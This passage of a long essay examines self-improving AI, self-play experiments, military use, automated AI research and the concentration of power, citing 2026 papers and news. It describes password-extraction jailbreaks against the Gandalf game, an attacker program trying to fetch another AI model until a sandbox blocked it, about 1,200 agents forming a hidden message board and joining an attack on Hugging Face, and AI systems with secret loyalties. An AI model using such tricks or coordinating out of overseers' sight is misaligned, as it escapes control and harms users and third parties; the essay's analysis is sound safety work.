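The most relevant experiment by an advocate is a chase game called Car Tag, one of two test games in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025). The paper studies self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against other versions of itself. In Car Tag, a fast car that can't turn sharply tries to catch a slower opponent who can turn at will. A missile chasing a slower but nimbler aircraft has the same problem. The paper gives the game's original name as the Homicidal Chauffeur, which Dharna and colleagues call unfortunate. It traces the game to a 1951 study by Rufus Isaacs for the RAND Corporation, which did research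 for the US Air Force.

Their main method has a foundation model write the players as short computer programs:

1. The model sees a pursuer, an evader, the score when they played each other and a few similar programs. It writes a new player that is supposed to be interestingly different.
2. The method looks up the most similar players in its archive and asks the model whether the new one is really new.
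3. A new kind of player goes into the archive. One that isn't new has to compete with its nearest neighbour, and only the better of the two stays.
4. The other side gets its turn, and so on until each side has produced 250 players.

A chase lasts up to 1,000 steps. If the pursuer catches the evader at step 300, the evader scores 0.3 and the pursuer 0.7. Each pair plays 100 times from random positions.

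The search produced a wide range of tactics. Some pursuers predicted where the evader was heading, and others simulated many possible futures before each turn. Some evaders invented imaginary objects to hide beside. The best pursuers matched or beat human-designed ones, but so did the best pursuer from a control experiment in which the model wrote new players without any information about how earlier ones had performed. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned the solutions from textbooks and published code. The elaborate search may add very little for a military problem that engineers have studied since 1951.

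The search added much more in the second game, Gandalf, where an attacker tries to trick a language model into revealing a password. Gandalf is the newer problem and the one that most resembles a cyberattack. It has seven levels of defence. One attacker got past a filter by asking for the password as numbers (CAT becomes 3, 1, 20) and decoding the reply. Another pretended to have misheard a nonsense word and asked what it could have been. The main method found attackers that beat each of the first six levels at least 70% of the time, but none that beat the seventh. The control never beat levels five to seven.

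Dharna and colleagues then had the methods write defences. Within ten rounds, the new defenders stopped all 18 strong attackers chosen for the test. The researchers conclude that defence was easier than attack in this game. That is encouraging, but the test used attackers the search had already found, and a real enemy would use new ones.

In their safety section, they describe both games as safe domains that can't affect the outside world or generate harmful knowledge. They also ran all the code in a sandbox, which blocked an attacker that tried to download another AI model to help it. They don't discuss military use, but they give one warning that fits it well: "attackers could exploit discovered vulnerabilities without disclosing/fixing them". A military cyber unit might do this by patching its own computers and saving the flaw for use against an enemy. Any AI that finds flaws creates the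 same temptation, but self-play makes it stronger, because the same run can produce both the attack and the patch, and the owner decides which to share.

### Where the games stop resembling a war

All of these games have a rule that decides who won, but a war may not have one. An army can win every battle and still not achieve what its government wanted, and nobody can replay the war 100 times from random positions to check.

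The players also have far more information than soldiers do. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulator gave each AI pilot its opponent's exact position, and the aircraft could use only their guns. Car Tag takes place on an endless, empty flat surface. Neither game includes civilians or opponents trying to surrender, so neither trains a program to recognise surrender.

The opponents are a problem too, because an AI that learns through self-play becomes good at beating the ones it has met. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that even programs that beat human champions can struggle against new or unusual opponents. They propose more varied opponents, which should help, but opponents in Car Tag vary only in how they steer. A wartime enemy might jam the radio, hide in a hospital or bribe the mechanics, and a generator that can't represent those tactics won't prepare an AI for them.

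All of this makes an automatically trained weapon less useful than its simulator results suggest, but not necessarily less dangerous, because a government may trust those results.

### Autonomous weapons and automatic generation

The wider literature on AI risk contains several arguments that autonomous weapons could make war more likely or more destructive. Some of these arguments apply largely regardless of who or what designed the weapon.

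The best-known worry is that such weapons make it politically easier to start a war, because a leader who sends machines doesn't have to explain dead soldiers to their families. This worry is serious but generic, like Dafoe's point about dictators and their soldiers. If anything, automatic generation might weaken both worries slightly, because relying on weapons that nobody fully understands would be riskier for a leader.

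Another argument is that if one side's weapons react in milliseconds, the other side can't risk waiting for an officer, so both hand over more decisions to machines than they would like. A false alarm could then set off a war before anyone had time to stop it. When a warning of American missiles appeared in 1983, an automatic system might have reported an attack, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided the warning was a mistake and didn't report one.

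Training on generated scenarios could make that worse. POET discards courses that are too easy, so a warning system trained on scenarios from a similar generator would see many attacks and very few uneventful periods when the right response is to do nothing. It might learn to expect an attack. A designer could avoid this by rewarding the generator for convincing false alarms, but would have to anticipate the problem.

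Automatic generation can also weaken human control. If a search invented the tactics, and the officer who approves every strike can't tell why the system selected a certain bridge as a target, the approval is close to a formality, even though the officer is technically in the loop. Hand-built neural networks are opaque too, so this is a difference of degree.

The difference is clearer with weapons that go on learning. An army can test a weapon, decide it is safe enough and then use it. But DARPA's programme aimed at systems that learn continuously while they work, and such a system gradually changes after it passes the test. DARPA saw the problem, since it asked for built-in safety limits, but those limits would have to hold for behaviour that the system hadn't yet learned when they were written.

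I think uncertainty about who is stronger matters most. Countries sometimes go to war because they misjudge each other's strength. Rivals can count tanks by satellite and watch exercises, but neither would reveal much about tactics found by a search and stored on a computer. The sudden jump that Clune describes would make strength even harder to judge, because an army's AI might improve enormously without any visible change in its equipment. A government might attack early because it feared a rival's jump, or too confidently because it thought it had made one itself. Rival armies also have plenty of enmity, which makes the leader less careful in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

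Armies generally prefer equipment that does the same thing every time, which could keep AI-GAs off the battlefield for years. That preference would probably fade if a rival started winning with AI-GAs.

### The Pentagon dispute and the promises on human control

Sakana took its two prohibitions from a dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes of advanced AI for national security. In early 2026 the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

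The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

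The case suggests that a supplier's rules about military use last only as long as the customer tolerates them. Sakana's rules may last longer because Japanese law favours similar limits, but the company has not had to publicly refuse a request from Japan's defence ministry.

A ministry that wants an advanced AI model today has to deal with a company, whose engineers may object. If an AI-GA did most of the inventing, a ministry with enough compute and a small, willing team could produce its own AI without an outside supplier who could refuse. This warning is specific to AI-GAs because it depends on how few people the method needs. It assumes that the ministry can obtain a working algorithm, which nobody has yet.

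Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) notes that no written statement included this agreement.

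Even in writing, it would leave open which decisions count. A rule that a person must approve each attack would cover the firing but not the months before, when a search produces the tactics and selects which opponents to practise against. A country could follow the rule without anyone having examined the tactics or the choice of opponents.

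## 2024 to 2026: compute, first movers and the concentration of power

Researchers have some power over the companies that employ them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Both companies gave way largely because they needed their experts. The OpenAI staff were supporting their boss, though, so this power doesn't always restrain a chief executive.

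An AI-GA could take that power away, though Clune and the other founding authors never made this argument. If an algorithm turns compute into better AI with only a few people overseeing it, whoever owns the compute no longer needs hundreds of willing experts, any of whom could refuse to work on something, tell a journalist about it, or take their knowledge to a rival. Automated research might let a dictator do without willing scientists, just as autonomous weapons, in Dafoe's warning, would let a dictator do without willing soldiers.

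It could make a lead last longer too, because ideas in AI spread partly when people change jobs. A company where ten people know a secret will probably keep it longer than one where a thousand do. But a trained AI is a file, and a thief who copied it would get a whole research staff at once.

### How many researchers compute could replace

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how big an automated workforce could be. The co-authors include Clune, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million automated researchers.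 Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as current models do. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models would go to these AIs, leaving none for customers. Even so, the low end of the estimate is far larger than any human research staff.

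The systems doing this work in 2026 are language models that people largely designed, so they aren't the product of an AI-GA. Clune expected the two paths to mix, though. The argument about power depends mainly on how much of the research still needs people who can refuse to do it, and the path a laboratory started on makes little difference.

The owner would still need some people to make the chips, supply the electricity and allow the data centre to be built nearby. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A town council might therefore be a bigger obstacle to an automated laboratory than its scientists are. The council can object to the noise or the water use, but it has no way of knowing which experiments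 the laboratory is running.

The owner also needs the AI to obey. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a hacking test set up a makeshift message board, and many of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An owner who used agents like these to replace staff who might refuse an order still couldn't be sure the order would be followed. Such unreliability makes it less likely that a small group could hold on to power, but only because people are more likely to lose control of the AI.

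### A model of accelerating research

How much power automated research could bring depends on how fast it goes. Economists often start with this equation:

(dA/dt)/A = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the quality of the software, for example how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute. R is research effort and k is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The number β measures how quickly research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas.

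While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady rate, and if λ is smaller, progress gradually slows.

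Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so every time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine take 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

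Bostrom's illustration in *Superintelligence* amounts to a difference of 1 once the AI does nearly all the work, so each doubling would take about half as long as the last. The newer estimates imply a slower takeoff, but one that would still happen faster than most governments can pass a law.

The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in an area. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains they credit to software may have come from bigger computers, which would make automated research look more powerful than it is. But Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true figure higher.

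### How scarce compute could stop it

The model assumes that better software always brings proportionally more research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training.

If a shortage of chips held R fixed, the growth rate would fall every time the software improved. With β at about 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, so a doubling that took four and a half months would be followed by one of nine months and one of eighteen. Progress can also slow when research effort is rising. With the average values above, effort has to rise by at least 65% each time software quality doubles (because 2^(1.01/1.40) is about 1.65), or progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

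The AI researcher Ege Erdil, one of the best-known supporters of this objection, argues that research depends on experiments as well as thinking, so adding researchers without adding chips soon brings very little benefit. To see how severe this limit could be, suppose research effort is 2/(1/L + 1/E), where L is the amount of thinking, E is the compute for experiments, and both start at 1. Ten times as much thinking raises research effort from 1 to about 1.8, and a million times as much raises it to just under 2.

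Nobody knows whether real research is like that. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The answer depended on whether experiments have to grow as the largest models do. If small experiments are good enough, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If not, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks impossible. More efficient software wouldn't help, because companies would use the savings to train larger models and the experiments would have to grow to match.

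Cunningham and colleagues ask how much useful research AI adds as it improves. They measure improvement with an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, they would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect is getting stronger.

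As of September 2026, the loop probably wasn't strong enough to run away by itself. That is evidence against a sudden winner, but it is less reassuring about the concentration of power. If every useful experiment needs an enormous computer, scarce compute slows the companies that already own such computers, but it also keeps them in front, because a small group with a brilliant idea can't test it.

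### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies improve at the same pace and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's (2^(6/12)). If capability doubles every three months, the leader's AI is four times as capable (2^(6/3)). The same six-month lead produces a much bigger gap in capability when progress is faster.

Copying helps the follower less when progress is faster. A company that always copies the leader within four months would face a gap of about 1.3 times at the slower pace and 2.5 times at the faster one. To keep the gap at 1.3 times at the faster pace, it would have to copy four times as quickly.

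The gap narrows again when progress slows, as it eventually must. A leader would therefore have limited time to turn its advantage into a lasting one, and the lead would amount to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage only if the leader succeeded. One way to do this is to sell the better AI and spend the money on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues mention another, in which rapid change gives a political elite a temporary increase in power that it uses to take over institutions.

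An AI that is four times as capable by some measure doesn't make its owner four times as powerful. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Factories, supply lines and medical trials would lag behind. A first mover might become extremely good at breaking into computers long before it could equip an army. It could still do a great deal of damage, because armies, banks and power grids depend on software.

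Chan and colleagues warn that governments, companies and countries can limit each other's power only as long as none of them can think and act far better than the rest. A country might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. A government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power.

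Clune's 2019 paper had no such warning, so putting his name to this article is a considerable change. The warning is also fairly specific. The speed comes from AI doing the work of AI researchers, so the warning doesn't depend on open-ended search or an algorithm inventing its own training environments.

### Coups without many plotters

Tom Davidson, another co-author of that article, had already described the danger inside a single country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many people to take part or stand aside, and the authors describe three ways around this:

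- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company builds systems that seem to serve their customers but really serve the company's head. Military robots could pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in a government have far better AI than everyone else and use it for weapons, strategy, persuasion or hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

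Only exclusive access depends much on a fast takeoff. The other two could happen even if AI progressed slowly, as long as it eventually became good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs.

Automated research would make secret loyalty easier to spread. People who train a new model have a chance to notice that something is wrong, but an AI training its successor could pass the loyalty on without the plotter interfering again. A true AI-GA might be harder to use this way because, on Clune's account, its makers wouldn't understand its product well enough to be sure whom it served. But an inspector wouldn't understand it either, so a loyalty that somebody did manage to build in could be very hard to find.

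Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their strongest AI with several independent groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. These measures are much better suited to guarding against a malicious owner than the sandboxes and selective searches in the open-endedness papers, because they give people outside the owner's control a way to object.

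However, several of the remedies rely on competition. A government can't buy from independent suppliers if only one supplier has AI good enough for the job. The audits also need inspectors who can understand systems that may be more capable than they are, and the company being audited may have good reasons to rush the inspectors.

Chan and colleagues suggest further protections, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and having outside inspectors work inside them permanently, as they do at American nuclear plants. Governments could also require AI systems to follow the law and give citizens' groups early access to AI that helps them detect abuses. They recognise that power over AI companies can also be abused. A government with the authority to slow down AI research could slow down every company except its favourite.

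### Sabotage as a deterrent

For rivalry between countries, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose something closer to Cold War deterrence. They expect that no powerful state would allow another to build AI that could dominate it, since it would be in danger whether or not the other state kept control of the AI. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that went too far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

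The sabotage could escalate from hackers secretly spoiling a training run to an attack on the data centre itself. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say clearly what would provoke each response, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They aim to prevent a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI overturns even the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at that state's mercy. They distinguish this from the sweeping advantages a state could gain from weapons that leave its rivals' nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure.

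The plan relies on compute being hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, and they want governments to track where the chips are and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. An AI-GA would need enormous compute, and therefore a large building that a rival's spies could look for. But the plan is poorly suited to Clune's sudden jump. If an experiment that had seemed harmless for months suddenly became far more capable, rivals would have had no reason to sabotage it until it might be too late. Destroying the data centre wouldn't help if the owner had already copied the AI somewhere else.

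A false alarm could be just as dangerous, because under MAIM even a project that failed could start a war. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead might tempt rivals into pre-emptive action, and a government can't easily tell a search that is about to advance suddenly from one that is going nowhere.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would only protect states from each other. It would not protect people whose own government uses AI against them, which is the danger Davidson and his co-authors describe. The controls on chips and trained model files would also leave advanced AI with the states and companies that already have it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, but the result would be more concentrated power in return for less misuse.

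### The case for rapid spread

Many people expect none of this to last long, because AI spreads quickly. Researchers publish papers, companies hire each other's staff, and developers train cheaper models on the answers of better ones. Chan and colleagues list this spread among the factors that could preserve checks on power. They cite a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

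Running AI also gets cheaper fast. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Somebody who couldn't afford the best AI last year may be able to run its equivalent this year on a modest budget. This supports Clune's view that small teams can take part, at least in using AI and experimenting with existing models.

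Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms help big computers more than small ones. In one study, progress in algorithms brought a 1.5-fold gain a year for small models and a 2.5-fold gain for the largest. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithm and T is training compute. With an algorithm of quality 10 and 10 units of compute, capability is 100. Somebody who stole the same algorithm but had only 1 unit of compute would get a capability of 1, so the leak would hardly help them. Nobody claims that real AI is this lopsided. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit big computers because those were the computers they were building. People limited to small computers might discover different algorithms.

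The four-month figure also compares released models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research systems internally, where a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. During a fast takeoff, a company might keep its best model for its own research and release nothing, so the gap between released models would be a poor guide to the real one.

The rapid spread of capable open models makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also gives criminals much better tools. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an open model called GLM 5.3 worked out how to hack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

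### Who has the compute

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds slightly slower growth in the chips sold each quarter, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. So the automated workforce that an owner could run is growing even without better software.

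Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. These figures don't break down the American share by company, but they do support the view that the United States and China would have most of the influence in any race between states, and that the United States is well ahead.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing by about three times a year. Unless compute has become much more expensive, Anthropic has probably been taking a growing share of the world's supply.

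These numbers support both sides. Very few newcomers could raise $10 billion every three months, which suggests that entering the field is getting harder. But Anthropic was a fairly small buyer in 2023 and had joined the leaders three years later, so OpenAI's first-mover advantage has so far not stopped a well-funded rival from catching up.

Sevilla writes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A shortage would favour large companies that own chips, because they could keep them for their own research, while universities and small start-ups that rent chips would have to pay more or wait.

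### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues treat this as evidence that automation is moving quickly, and it is the most direct support for the idea that compute is starting to replace researchers. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the 26% may not be the hardest part. If the rest includes deciding what to try next, people could still slow down all the other work.

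OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share may have been tiny at first, but a company short of chips wouldn't give so many more of them to AI coding systems unless it thought those systems were useful.

Evidence about the speed of progress is harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of the company's own code after their first stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If AI-led research caused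 the faster fall, it could be the start of the acceleration in the growth model.

A forum commenter, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years and then caught up all at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the time of the jump as two years of research coming together. On this account, the jump came from ordinary human work and a backlog of unused compute. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it fits the timing well and makes the seven-fold figure much weaker evidence for automated research. The figure is still some evidence that compute matters, since OpenAI needed a lot of it to catch up.

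For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually good access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason if copying is easy, and it suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could make good use of what it knows. The redactions also mean the public can't check much of what it is told about how close Anthropic is to automating its own research.

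Some companies have begun to discuss slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its loss figures too. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. For instance, it measures only the first stage of training and misses the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while improving the skills that automated research needs most.

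## 2026: what advocates say as they build self-improving AI

In May 2026, Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco company, launched publicly with $650 million and a plan to build AI that improves itself. Its co-founders include Clune; Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues; and Richard Socher, who had worked on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and founded the chatbot company You.com. According to *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), the team also includes Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

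Until then, the advocates had mostly written about the dangers of a technology that someone might build one day. As founders, they can help decide who gets to use it.

Clune now uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. This is looser than his 2019 usage, because a self-improving AI can start from a language model that people designed. Other companies are also imprecise, with some using "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives in improving models and others only for AI that improves them with full autonomy, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains.

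### Twenty-five people and $410 million of compute

In July, Recursive committed about $410 million, nearly two-thirds of what it had raised, to one multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that the company employs about 25 people and that investors valued it at $4.65 billion, or about $186 million per employee. Recursive's system proposes a change to an AI, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses what to try next. Socher told TechCrunch that "it's less about headcount and more about agent count". The company says it won't sign a smaller deal than this one.

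This is close to the arrangement that could take away researchers' power to refuse. But for now, each of the 25 is probably hard to replace. If five of them resigned over a military contract, the company would lose a fifth of the people who understand its system. Their influence will shrink only if the agents get good enough that the company no longer needs these people.

$410 million is also a small sum compared with what the leading companies spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about that much on compute every four days. Recursive is therefore unlikely to gain a monopoly unless it finds a far more efficient method than its rivals have, which is roughly the missing ingredient that Clune wrote about in 2019. Recursive also rents its computers, so Amazon could in principle cut it off if it considered Recursive dangerous, whereas a company with its own data centres couldn't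 be cut off in this way.

As of early December 2026, Recursive doesn't seem to have published any rules on who may use its AI, whether it would sell to armed forces, or which discoveries it would keep secret. The company is very young and may see no need for such rules before it has much to sell. But Sakana AI, which does similar research, has at least named two military uses it won't support.

Secrecy may turn out to be the most important issue. In 2019, Clune said he didn't want the issues around AI-GAs to remain the secret knowledge of a few experts, but a company whose value depends on its method has good reason to keep it secret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected developers to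 keep advanced research systems for internal use, and power concentration was among the worries they raised most often. The interviews took place before Recursive appeared in public, so they aren't about that company, but they show that people doing this kind of work were already thinking about who would hold the results.

### Clune's reasons for building it

Clune published his essay about the company because many people had asked him why he works on self-improving AI given the risks. He writes that he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it, and he tells worried readers that he is worried too.

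He gives three reasons. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide nearly free personal education and create abundance without further damage to nature, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks people will inevitably invent self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. And he thinks open-ended algorithms can themselves make AI development safer.

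Clune calls the risks "tremendous" and says that open-ended algorithms pose unique risks because they are creative, can surprise people and never stop discovering things. The surprises he describes come from the algorithm itself, and he doesn't mention criminals who might use it, armies that might want it, or owners who might use it to dominate everyone else. One of his references, the 2024 *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, lists malicious uses among AI's risks, but he cites it as a call to prioritise safety.

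Clune comes closest to warning about power when he says "we need to completely rethink resource allocation" so that the least well-off benefit from AI. He clearly cares about who gains from superintelligence, and this remark is more direct than anything on the subject in his 2019 paper. But giving people resources is different from giving them power. Suppose one company's AI did most of the world's work and the company paid everyone a generous income. Nobody would be poor, but the company could threaten to stop the payments whenever a government tried to regulate it. Clune also doesn't say who would reallocate the resources, or why the AI's owners would agree.

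### Does inevitability justify joining in?

Clune's second reason depends heavily on what other developers do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the choice as a game in which one party decides whether to start recursive self-improvement while another makes the same decision. Conitzer also argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

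A simple invented example shows what the argument from inevitability needs. Suppose a careless company will build self-improving AI whatever anyone else does, with a 30% chance of disaster. A careful company could build it with only a 10% chance. But if the careful company joins in, the careless one hurries, and its own risk goes up to 40%. Let p be the careful company's chance of finishing first. The total risk is then:

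0.1p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 − 0.3p

Joining lowers the risk below the original 30% only if p, the careful company's chance of winning, is greater than one third. The risk falls to 25% if that chance is even, but rises to 37% if it is one in ten. So joining doesn't necessarily lower the risk, even if somebody will build the technology anyway and Clune would be more careful than they would.

Clune has two decent replies. First, Recursive may be too small to make anyone hurry. If so, the careless company's risk stays at 30% and joining can only help. Second, a careful company that loses can still share its safety methods with the winner. Researchers have already shared one such method by publishing Rainbow Teaming, which finds weaknesses in language models.

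Not everyone else who works on the technology agrees that it is inevitable. Anthropic's researchers wrote in June that it isn't, and in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

The example also treats disaster as an accident, which a careful company is less likely to have. But care does much less to prevent power concentration. Even if Recursive won the race without an accident, a small group of founders and investors would have the most powerful technology in the world, and the public would have to hope they used it well.

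### Socher's case for several superintelligences

Socher has come closer than Clune to saying who should control self-improving AI if it is built. In an interview with Thought Economics, he argues that having multiple superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe towards zero. This balance-of-power argument suggests that he wouldn't want Recursive to be the only company with a superintelligence.

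Whether he is right depends on whether the other superintelligences can stop a dangerous one. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of ending up with somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe. If one good superintelligence can stop all the bad ones, a catastrophe happens only if all five are bad, which has a chance of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If one bad superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Adding more superintelligences lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

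Power concentration is probably closer to the first case, because taking over a country or an economy takes time, and rivals with equally good AI could notice and resist. Some kinds of misuse are closer to the second. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, deliver it and inject it into each patient. They think attack and defence are more likely to keep pace in hacking, where both sides can work at the speed of AI. In war, several armies with similar AI might deter each other, or each might be tempted to attack first.

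The argument also needs the superintelligences to arrive at about the same time, which a fast takeoff could prevent.

In public, Socher mostly talks about science. In the TechStuff podcast episode *The Man Building the Last AI Humans Will Need to Design*, he said he wants to build a "eureka machine", an AI that produces its own scientific breakthroughs. The goal is appealing, but such a machine could probably discover poisons too, as MegaSyn did.

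### Three other warnings about the same technology

Three other texts from 2026 discuss self-improving AI, and all of them name at least one danger from people that Clune's essay leaves out.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June. Clark had co-written the 2018 study of malicious use. Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI builds its successors by itself.

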